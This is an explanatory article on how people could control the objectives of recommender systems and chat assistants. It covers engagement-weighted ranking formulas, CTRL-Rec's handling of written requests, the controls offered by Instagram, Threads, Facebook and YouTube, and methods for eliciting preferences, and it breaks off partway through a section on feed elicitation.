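# Giving people control over the objectives of algorithms that shape their behavior

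## What does it mean to control a system's objective?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, films or products, for each user. Its objective is the quantity that its owner builds it to increase. On most large social platforms, that quantity is mainly some form of engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments or watch time. Chat assistants and software that assigns deliveries to couriers also have objectives. The owner usually chooses the objective, but the results affect other people. Researchers and some platforms have proposed giving those people a say in the choice. What control they could have depends on how the software works.

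### How a recommender ranks

A large platform holds far more items than it could score in detail for every visit, so the software starts by retrieving a shortlist. The description of the "For You" feed that X (2026) published with its source code in May sets out the steps. One component collects recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another searches the rest of the site for posts similar to those the person has engaged with before. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts that contain muted words. A neural network then takes the person's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, from liking it to reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

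score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them gets a lower score. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, the highest-scoring posts become the feed.

Other platforms use the same basic method with different details. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, describes the typical core as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of extra terms. *ReAlign* (2026), a technical paper on re-ranking, uses the same weighted sum and lists clicks, watch time, likes and shares as the usual inputs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes one basic method behind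 both online shops' product carousels and social timelines, in which the system scores a large set of candidates and shows the top ones in descending order.

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1 and a comment at 10, and two posts, a quarrel and a tutorial, compete for the top of someone's feed.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.65 |
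| Tutorial | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 |

The quarrel scores more than twice as high as the tutorial, although this person is four times as likely to like the tutorial. The order depends on the comment weight, which somebody at the company chose. With a weight of 3, the posts would tie at 0.23, and with any lower weight the tutorial would come first.

A ratio of ten is realistic. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Business Insider's reading of the code X released in August 2026, in which a like earns about 0.5 points, a reply 5 and copying a post's link 20. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), an X user's commentary on the code from early December, puts a like at 0.708 and a predicted tap on "not interested" at −55.72, against −43.2 in August. One user's reading is weak evidence for the exact figures, but it does show that X keeps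 changing the weights and that people find out afterwards if somebody reads the code for them.

### Why behavior can misreport wants

Ranking by predicted reactions relies on revealed preference, which is what a person's behavior suggests they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a setting, a survey answer or a written request. The two often agree, but they can differ when people comment, because people comment on things they enjoy and on things they can't stand. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes comments as ambiguous for this reason, along with likes, watch time and even follows, since some people follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them. It puts settings and survey answers among the clearest signals.

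A study of X found something close to the quarrel example, as reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026). In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his co-authors recruited 715 American users, collected their feeds through a browser extension and asked them about their values. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their stated values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people used them to engage with posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the mismatch, and X has since changed its ranking code.

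Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem goes deeper than a company's desire for advertising money, because it would arise even on a platform that sincerely wanted its users to be happy. Their opening example is a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill it, but can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will take them away.

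Their model gives each person two decision-makers. An impulsive one ("system 1") reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals, the person moves on to the next without thinking. Only when the item fails to appeal does a reflective one ("system 2") get to decide whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective side;
- W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time;
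- q, the chance after each item that the reflective side still wants more;
- p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. While the reflective side still wants content, the person gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the person gets nothing from the content and loses W per item until the impulsive side lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the parts gives:

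expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side keeps the person off the platform altogether.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0. The average session is then 10 items long and worth 10 units to the person. If the platform improves the content so that it holds the reflective side's interest longer, raising q to about 0.93, sessions grow to 14 items worth 14 units. If it instead makes the content more moreish, raising p to 0.8, sessions also grow to 14 items but are worth only 6 units. A platform that sees only session length cannot tell these changes apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions reach 20 items at the point where the net benefit falls to zero, and any further increase makes the person quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness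 varies, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the person with a net benefit of exactly zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues make a judgment when they treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones, and someone who thinks an evening of idle scrolling needs no justification might not accept it. They don't claim that gripping content is always bad. In a variant of the model where more gripping items are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit rise together for a while, then diverge. The model shows that good intentions are not enough, because a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked a person's feed with a browser plug-in, using only that person's activity, would face the same ambiguity as the platform. Resolving that ambiguity requires other information, and the obvious source is what people say they want.

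### Five things a person might control

"Control over the algorithm" can mean at least five different powers. They affect different parts of the ranking formula, and only some of them change the objective.

| What people control | What it changes | Objective or input |
|---|---|---|
| The signals they send | Predictions about that person, or which items are eligible | Input |
| The weights in their own ranking | What counts toward the score for that person | Objective, for one person |
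| Who does the ranking | The whole formula, which someone else writes | Objective, from the choices on offer |
| The data the system learns from | Predictions about many people | Input |
| The rules that apply to everyone | Weights, limits or goals across the platform | Objective, for everyone, if the rule reaches weights or goals |

The difference between an input and an objective is easy to miss because changing either can produce the same feed. Suppose the person in the example presses "see less" on the quarrel, and the predicted chance of a comment drops from 0.06 to 0.02. The quarrel now scores 0.25 and the tutorial leads. Suppose instead that the person cuts the comment weight from 10 to 2. The quarrel then scores 0.17 and the tutorial leads with 0.22. A week later, the person loses their temper and replies to a stranger. In the first case, the predicted chance of a comment rises again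 and is still multiplied by 10. In the second, it is multiplied by 2, so the outburst adds only a fifth as much to the score.

Most of the controls that platforms offer belong in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues define a user control as a setting that affects the ranking or visibility of future items, and their examples are following, blocking, muting and asking to see less. Muting a word on X has a stronger effect than sending a signal, because X removes posts with that word before scoring, but it doesn't change how X scores everything else. Some features are hard to classify, such as Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics the system has inferred for them and lets them add or remove some. These edits are inputs if Instagram feeds them to the model as more evidence about the person, but they change the objective if Instagram adds a term to the score for matching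 a chosen topic. People can't tell from the screen which of these Instagram does.

Control of the weights exists mostly in research prototypes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gave people sliders for a list of basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and re-ranked their feeds to match. The prototype reordered only posts that a platform's "For You" feed had already selected using an engagement objective. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) adds a term to the usual sum, based on how well an item satisfies a request in ordinary language. The platform, or potentially the user, could set that term's weight, which determines how much the request counts.

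People who choose a ranker don't have to design an objective themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for the social network Bluesky. Anyone with a Bluesky account can try, inspect and adjust it. One person has little control over the training data, because platforms train their models on the logged behavior of very many people. Withholding one person's records barely changes the predictions, so people who want to use data as leverage have to act together. Even if they do, the objective's weight on comments stays at 10.

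Rules that apply to every user can be blunt and effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite Facebook's 2021 decision to stop using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Under that rule, if the quarrel in the example is political, its score falls from 0.65 to 0.05. Facebook made that decision itself, but users could take part in such decisions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that small groups of users could deliberate at length and that platforms could apply the results to everyone.

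Rules can also govern company objectives that personal settings can't change. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objectives within a company. The lowest is the terms in the ranking function. Next are the metrics used to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether to launch a new feature, then the goals that teams pursue over six to twelve months, and finally company-wide targets such as daily users and revenue. A person with full control of their own weights changes only the lowest level, so the company can go on launching whatever features bring people back most often.

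### People with no settings

All of this assumes that the affected person is a user who can adjust the system's settings, but many affected people are not. A delivery company may use software that assigns jobs to reduce customers' waiting time. The courier can accept or decline a job but cannot change the software's objective. When an employer uses software to rank job applications, the employer is the user, and applicants often see neither the criteria nor their scores.

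People who make content can use settings to control what they see, but not how widely their own posts are shown. *X is testing a tool…* (Bell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X began testing a feature that tells people whether the company has "shadowbanned" their posts, meaning restricted them without notice. The feature lets people see a restriction but not change it. Because they can't control their reach directly, they try to influence their audience instead, for instance by asking followers to like a post because they believe the algorithm rewards likes. There is also less evidence about creators than about viewers. The long-running platform experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which compare ranked with chronological feeds, measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce the content.

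### The case for control and the first doubts

The simplest argument for control is autonomy. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, makes it in an essay that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reprints. He writes that following an account used to be a real way to shape your feed, but that it quietly stopped working as recommendations took over. He thinks people are uneasy about social media partly because they sense that "the experience is happening to them rather than being shaped by them". The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but Mosseri isn't disinterested, since he also thinks that giving people more agency is good for Instagram's business.

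A second argument for user control is that people's choices provide information about what they value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls controls and settings, where a platform has them, the most robust guide to what users value in the long run. The Kleinberg model suggests why, since a person can report whether a 14-item session was worth it, but this can't be inferred from the session's length. Careless choices weaken this argument more than the first, because they are poor evidence of what people want, though people may still have a right to choose their own feed carelessly.

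Control might also act as a check on the owner. DiResta and Kramer point out that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly all of the state attorneys general. If an owner's account of what is possible can change that much under pressure, there is a case for not leaving the objective to the owner. Signals are not much use for this purpose, because the owner still decides what to do with them.

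Detailed controls take more effort to use than simple ones, and few people use the controls they already have. Manipulation is a harder problem. The system's owner chooses the options, sets the defaults and words the questions, all of which can affect what people say they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with survey wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. An owner could use a setting in the same way, then point out that users had chosen it.

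How one person sets up their feed usually affects other people. Someone who enjoys quarrels and turns the comment weight up to 20 gets the arguments they wanted, but their replies go to strangers. Some people report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds. Mosseri also worries that once AI can generate a whole app to suit each person, two people who each have exactly what they wanted may no longer have anything in common to talk about.

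## How can one person's request change what a system does?

Someone who types "more tutorials, fewer arguments" gives a recommender information that their clicks may not contain. But a ranking formula adds up numbers, so the software has to turn the request into a number before it can affect the ranking. *CTRL-Rec*, which Micah Carroll and six co-authors published in October 2025, describes one way to do this. Instagram, Facebook, Threads and YouTube have since released features that accept written requests, though the companies explain much less about how these features work.

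### Turning a sentence into a score

CTRL-Rec first uses a large language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a summary of an item matches a request. Whole-number ratings are coarse, so CTRL-Rec averages the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives 70% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the rating is 4.3.

Judging everything this way would be hopeless on a large platform, because each new request would need a separate query for every item, and there can be billions of items. The researchers therefore use the judge only to produce training examples, then train a pair of faster models to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Both are embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers. One of them, f, produces a list for the person and their request. The other, g, produces a list for the item. To estimate the judge's rating, the software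 multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

v(person, item, request) ≈ f(person, request) · g(item)

Here v is how satisfied the person would be with the item, given their request. Suppose each list had only two entries, one for how instructive something is and one for how heated. A request for calm instruction might become (1, −0.5). A tutorial at (0.9, 0) would get 0.9, and a quarrel at (0.4, 0.6) would get 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Real lists are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

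The method is fast because an item's list doesn't depend on the request, so the platform can compute all the lists in advance. When a request arrives, the platform runs an embedding model once and does some quick arithmetic. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the researchers estimate that this is at least 100 million times as efficient as consulting the judge directly.

The models were trained on MovieLens, a public dataset with about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 films. Google's Gemini wrote all the requests in the 220,000 training examples after reading users' rating histories, and Meta's Llama 3.1 rated how well randomly chosen films matched them. The requests covered ten types, including passing moods, standing rules, tastes the person hopes to acquire and comparisons such as a funny version of *Blade Runner*. So v is a fast estimate of how well Llama would rate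 an item's fit to a request. If Llama mistakes a heated argument with slides for a tutorial, the recommender will probably make the same mistake. A platform could retrain the system on its own users' requests, but it would still need a way to judge which items fit them.

### Who decides how much a request counts

The new number joins the usual sum:

score = usual score + w_control × v(person, item, request)

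In the earlier example, the quarrel scored 0.65 and the tutorial 0.30. If the quarrel scores 0.1 for how well it fits the request and the tutorial scores 0.9, the control weight determines which ranks higher.

| w_control | Quarrel | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.4375 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

If w_control is below 0.4375, the quarrel stays on top, even if the software interpreted the request correctly and recalculated both scores. So whoever sets w_control decides whether the request changes the order. The user could set it, but companies normally choose ranking weights through A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. A company that compares only engagement will tend to keep the weight low if honoring requests reduces clicks.

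A user who sets w_control still has no say over the other weights. Suppose the person sets it to 1, which puts the tutorial well ahead, and the company later doubles the comment weight from 10 to 20. The quarrel now scores 1.35 and the tutorial 1.30, so the quarrel ranks higher even though the person's request and setting haven't changed.

In their experiments, the researchers ranked the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and combined the two rankings because this worked better than adding the raw scores. They suspect that the raw scores caused trouble because engagement and fit scores are spread out so differently. Suppose three films have engagement scores of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01, and fit scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For the third film to overtake the first, w_control has to exceed 4.45. If the first film's engagement score were 0.03, w_control would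 only have to exceed 0.1. No single weight works well for both lists of raw scores, but the rankings are identical in the two cases, so a given weight has the same effect on each when rankings are combined.

Ranks would also protect the request from the doubled comment weight, which widens the quarrel's lead but can't move it higher than first. But ranks discard the size of the gaps, so a film that fits the request far better than the next one gets the same one-place advantage as a film that fits slightly better.

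Ranks also make the weight harder to interpret. In a study with real users, the researchers set w_control to 0.995. If the weights on the request and on engagement add up to 1, engagement has a weight of 0.005, which can still change the order in a ranking of 87,000 films. A film that ranks first for fit with the request but 80,000th for engagement would lose to one that ranks 400th for fit and first for engagement. The request would narrow the field to a few hundred films, and engagement would still help to choose among them.

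### Getting past the shortlist

All of this assumes that the software scores the tutorial, which it may not. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 short videos for a person, partly by how well they match what that person usually interacts with. Only those videos get a full score. For posts from accounts that an Instagram user follows, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a larger preselection of about 700, of which the system scores about 500. If someone who has never watched a history video asks for some, none might reach the shortlist, and raising w_control would then only reorder videos about other things.

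Many earlier systems that use language models on feeds can consider only a small set of candidates because the models are slow. CTRL-Rec avoids this limit by comparing two lists of numbers, which is fast enough to do for a whole catalog. The platform can therefore use the request to choose the shortlist as well as to order it.

In 2020, Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht applied the idea of *reachability* to recommenders. An item is reachable for a person if they could get the system to recommend it by changing something within their control, such as how they rate films.

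*CTRL-Rec* tests a looser version of this by measuring how far one person could make their recommendations resemble someone else's. The experiment used random pairs of MovieLens users, a source and a target, and the top ten films that an engagement-based recommender suggested for each. The goal was to steer the source's list toward the target's. The first attempt used only filters for genre and decade, like those on the film-rating site Letterboxd, and a program chose promising combinations based on the most common genres and decades in the target list. The second attempt added written requests, with Gemini playing the user. Gemini compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, examined the result and revised, for up to three rounds. Because the two lists often had no film in common, the main measure was the distance between their average embeddings.

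Filters alone closed most of the gap between lists that started far apart. Adding requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for very different pairs and about 30% for similar ones. The two lists also generally shared more films, although they shared fewer in one group of distant pairs.

Gemini could see the exact list it was aiming for, which people can't, and the researchers kept the best of its attempts. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on what requests can do than to a forecast of what people will achieve with them. Each target was also a list that the engagement-based recommender had already produced for somebody, but a person trying to get away from such a recommender may want a list that it wouldn't produce for anyone.

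### A trial with film fans

The researchers also gave the system to 19 Letterboxd users, with recommendations based on each person's ratings. Everyone spent eight minutes looking for films with only the filters and eight minutes with the filters and a box for written requests, and the researchers varied the order. Participants could mark films as "Interested" or "Watched", and they rated each version on seven-point scales afterward.

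| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (no significant difference) |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (no significant difference) |
| Share of films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The largest gain by far was in how easily people could say what they wanted, which is the most direct effect of giving them a text box. The gains in control and satisfaction were smaller and only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many measures. Participants could see which version had the new feature, and some knew the team personally, so politeness may explain a little of the improvement. They were also young (21 to 36) and keen enough on films to log them online.

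With 19 people, the study could have missed a modest fall or rise in engagement. It measured engagement by clicks on "Interested" during a half-hour session, which are weak evidence of how much people would watch over several months. A platform deciding whether to offer such a control would want to know the long-term effect on viewing.

People used the text box in ways that filters don't allow. One participant wrote a detailed query, then realized, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want", and left her requests vague on purpose. Another asked for films that he and his partner could enjoy together, although the system had only his ratings. The researchers didn't try to handle requests about the list as a whole, such as half comedies and half documentaries, and a method that scores each film separately has no obvious way to meet such requests.

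### What the platforms let people ask

One of CTRL-Rec's authors worked at Meta's research lab, but the paper describes Meta's role as purely advisory. Meta didn't say in its announcements for Instagram and Threads whether those products use a similar method.

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature works with topics. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that it started in the United States with Reels, the app's short videos. It spread to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and is now available worldwide in English. A change in one part of the app applies everywhere. Some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which is at least a sign that a listed interest had an effect.

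In the essay that Civic Tech Field Guide reprints, Adam Mosseri explains why Instagram can now show people these topics. Ranking systems have long represented posts as coordinates on a kind of map, with similar posts close together, but people couldn't read the coordinates. A language model can name a cluster of posts in ordinary words.

Other kinds of request to Instagram's Your Algorithm may fail. Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* reports that Instagram returned a "no results found" message when asked for posts from followed accounts. Mosseri says the company is working on requests for people, moods and types of content. For now, people can see posts from accounts they follow in a separate "Following" feed, but they can't use Your Algorithm to bring those posts back into the main feed.

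Facebook's version, which Meta launched on October 13, 2026, for both the main feed and Reels, is more conversational. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot in their own words what they like. After someone presses "Not interested", Facebook may ask a follow-up question about what they disliked. That could help a lot, because a person might reject a post for its subject, its author or its tone, and the button alone can't distinguish these. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session, according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). In early November, the feature was still available only to selected users, according to Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026).

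On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Threads then adjusts their feed for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) lists the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom as the countries where the feature was available at launch. Anyone can repost another person's request to apply it to their own feed. A public post is fine for someone who wants more basketball during a game, but it's a poor way to ask for fewer posts about alcohol or miscarriage because it shows everyone what the person is trying to avoid.

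YouTube applies a written request to a separate "custom feed" on the Home page, and people can switch back to the main feed at any time. YouTube's examples include "evening wind down with long documentaries" (Yildirim, 2026, *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI*). YouTube tested the feature in May 2026 with one feed per account. It began a wider rollout on October 22 with three feeds, or eight for subscribers to YouTube Premium, which costs $15.99 a month in the United States. Users must be in the United States, signed in, at least 13 and using YouTube in English, and the feature doesn't work on tablets (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). They must also keep their watch and search history on, so people who have turned off their history, another form of control, can't use custom feeds.

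YouTube also restricts what people can request. Custom feeds are private, but prompts had to follow the company's Community Guidelines when it launched the test in May, according to Thurrott's *YouTube Launches AI-Powered Custom Feed in the US*.

How long a request lasts affects what it is useful for. A Dear Algo request lasts three days, which suits a live event or a television series that the person hasn't caught up on, but someone who never wants to see war films discussed on Threads would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year. YouTube's prompts are more convenient for lasting preferences because they expire only after 30 days without use. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings, includes a button that hides suggested posts for 30 days but gives no duration for topics that people enter in Your Algorithm, and neither does Instagram's announcement.

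In their descriptions of these features, Instagram, Threads and YouTube also leave out the equivalent of w_control, the weight a request gets relative to predicted engagement. Meta lists ten of the predictions it uses to rank Instagram posts from followed accounts, including how likely the first post is to keep a person in the feed for the rest of the session, but it doesn't publish their weights there. It describes the system for suggested posts separately. A person who asks for more tutorials therefore can't tell whether Instagram has given the request a weight of 0.2 or 1. The "From Running" labels show which posts an interest brought in, but not which posts it failed to displace.

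YouTube's design partly avoids that competition, since a custom feed exists to serve the prompt. But YouTube warns on its help page for the experimental version that videos watched in a custom feed are added to the person's normal watch history and may influence their main recommendations. Someone who opens a meditation feed every night may start to see meditation videos on the Home page, where that viewing history is one more input to the usual ranking. YouTube also says it is monitoring the feature's effect on views, watch time and revenue. If custom feeds reduced those, the company could change or withdraw them regardless of what people had requested.

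A control also has to be easy to find. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes experiments that would let people pull down the home screen to open Your Algorithm, or change their topics from a panel between videos.

### Instructions to a chat assistant

A person can also tell a chat assistant how to behave, which adds to the text its language model is given instead of reordering a ranked list. The model writes a reply piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Custom instructions are text that the person writes once and the app adds to every new conversation. A personality setting generally adds text that the company has written. Neither changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, which are the same for someone who asks for blunt answers as for someone who asks for gentle ones. If the person deletes the instruction, the next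 conversation starts without it.

A custom instruction is an input under the earlier distinction between inputs and objectives, but it can work like a change of objective because the company has trained the model to treat instructions as goals. For example, an assistant told to quiz a student instead of giving answers will pursue a different aim for the whole conversation. How far it complies depends on its training, including whose instructions the company has trained it to put first.

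Some companies publish the order in which their models should prioritize instructions. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model), then instructions from users. Defaults such as tone rank last, so users can change them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude similarly lets businesses adjust Claude's behavior within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it within the limits the business sets. A customer can ask a bank's assistant for shorter answers, but can't make it discuss recipes if the bank has ruled them out. Anthropic also gives users some protections that a business can't remove. For example, Claude should tell people when it can't help with something, even if it can't say why, so that they can look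 for help elsewhere.

A published order doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, but people can roughly check the effect of their own instructions by asking the same question several times with an instruction on and several times with it off, then comparing the answers. This is much harder with a feed, because the available posts change between visits and what the person does during the first test can alter the results of the second.

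## How can a system learn what a person wants from it?

A written request helps only if it describes what the person wants. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may want wordplay but get political satire, and may not realize that the difference matters until they see the satire. Preference elicitation means finding out such preferences by asking questions or offering choices. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a trade-off between the time and mental effort a person spends and how much the system's choices still differ from the person's own. An hour of questions might reduce that difference further, but few people would spend an hour deciding what to read over lunch.

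### Six ways of asking

| Way of asking | What one answer reveals | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an item | How much the person likes it, but not why | One tap |
| Choosing between two items | Which one the person prefers, but not why | Looking at both |
| Critiquing a suggestion ("like this, but shorter") | What to change, and in which direction | Working out what is wrong with it |
| Moving a slider | How much one quality should count everywhere | Easy to move, hard to set well |
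| Writing a description | Several wishes at once | Thinking of what to say |
| Answering a language model's questions | Details the person hadn't thought to mention | Several minutes or more |

Ratings take little effort to give, but the system has to guess the reason behind them. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) describe a participant who pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. In a critique, the person gives the reason, and one version of Pilot let people do this by tapping labels inside each post. One participant saw a post labeled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other.

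People can only critique something they have already seen, so the best kind of question may change during a conversation. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people conversations with a recommender and asked which reply they preferred at each stage. People preferred questions about attributes, such as genre, when the need was vague, and choices between particular items once it was clearer. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in every situation, and only 25% thought so of item choices. The study did not test whether the questions people preferred lead to better recommendations.

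People use sliders to say how much they value a quality in general, but their later choices may not match those settings. Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, let 106 people adjust how much relevance, novelty and diversity counted in film recommendations. In each of eight rounds, participants saw a list that used their weights next to one that used relevance alone. On average, they gave the relevance-only lists 3.2 stars out of 5 and the weighted lists 2.3 or 2.7, depending on the method that combined the weights. Within the weighted lists, they tended to pick the more relevant films over the more novel and diverse ones. They may have overestimated their taste for novelty, or they may have wanted unfamiliar films on the list without wanting to watch one right away.

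### Learning from a choice

Choices between two items have a simple and widely used mathematical model. It has to allow for inconsistency, because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on measuring the preferences of language models, therefore recommends recording the probability that someone picks one option over another instead of a fixed order. The Bradley-Terry model gives a formula for that probability:

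P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is how much the person values each item, and the chance that they choose one item over the other depends only on the difference between the two values. If the values are equal, each item has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of how developers train language models on people's comparisons, uses the same model and calculates u from the features of each reply.

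Suppose a feed contains a quarrel and a tutorial, as in the earlier example. The person often replies to quarrels, so the software gives a 70% probability to their being a "debater", who values the quarrel 2 units more than the tutorial. It gives the other 30% to their being a "learner", who values the tutorial 2 units more. The software asks which post they would rather see, and they pick the tutorial. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a person would give this answer:

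learner: 0.30 × 0.881 = 0.264

debater: 0.70 × 0.119 = 0.083

new probability of learner = 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.083) = 0.76

One answer has raised the probability of "learner" from 30% to 76%. If the person picks a tutorial over a quarrel again, the probability rises to 96%, but if they pick the quarrel, it falls back to 30% because the two answers cancel out.

### Choosing the next question

The software can also work out, before asking a question, how much it is likely to learn from the answer. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty remaining after the answer. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

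With a 70–30 split, the software starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The person has a 35% chance of picking the tutorial, which would leave 0.80 bits, and a 65% chance of picking the quarrel, which would leave 0.31. The weighted average is 0.48 bits, so the question would reduce uncertainty by 0.40 bits on average. The same calculation gives much lower values for two other questions.

| Question | Chance that a learner picks the first | Chance that a debater picks the first | Expected gain |
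|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial or quarrel? | 88% | 12% | 0.40 bits |
| Tutorial or advertisement? | 88% | 73% | 0.02 bits |
| One of two near-identical tutorials? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The answer to the last question is the hardest to predict, but the software would learn nothing from it, because learners and debaters are equally likely to give any particular answer. A question is useful if different kinds of people would answer it differently.

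*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this rule to clinicians who compare pairs of treatment outcomes. Practical systems need shortcuts because the exact calculation is usually too slow. After every answer, the software would have to simulate many possible sets of preferences for each candidate question. Information gain is still the standard choice, according to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), partly because earlier research found that systems using it learn faster and ask easier questions than those using one well-known alternative.

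Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) let software ask people to rank several items or select an example. The software chose questions by weighing how much information an answer would provide against how long it would take. In a task where people judged whether words were positive or negative, this cut learning time by more than 57% compared with asking for labels alone.

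These methods can only distinguish between possibilities that the designers have included. For example, someone who enjoys quarrels about chess but hates all others is neither a learner nor a debater. The system can't discover this by offering a choice between the tutorial and the quarrel, but it might by asking an open question.

### Interviews by a language model

Li and colleagues compared open questions with several alternatives. They gave each of 388 people five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. For some participants, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the article task, two more groups labeled existing articles, which the software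 chose at random or for variety. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, and the researchers scored it by the probability it had given to the person's actual answer.

GPT-4's questions did better than written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted toward the score. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the study was too small to rule out chance on the moral subject. People generally found answering questions at least as easy as writing a paragraph, and often easier. These results are suggestive, since only 20 to 30 people tested each combination of method and subject.

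*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, in which 400 people judged feeds made from real Bluesky posts. Everyone first wrote a plain description of a feed they would like. About half then wrote a new description, following instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The others answered a language model's questions about similar things, and the model wrote a new description for them. Each person then rated the top 20 posts from their first and second feeds and said which feed they preferred.

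| Preference | After an interview | After guided writing |
|---|---|---|
| New feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| First feed | 29% | 28% |

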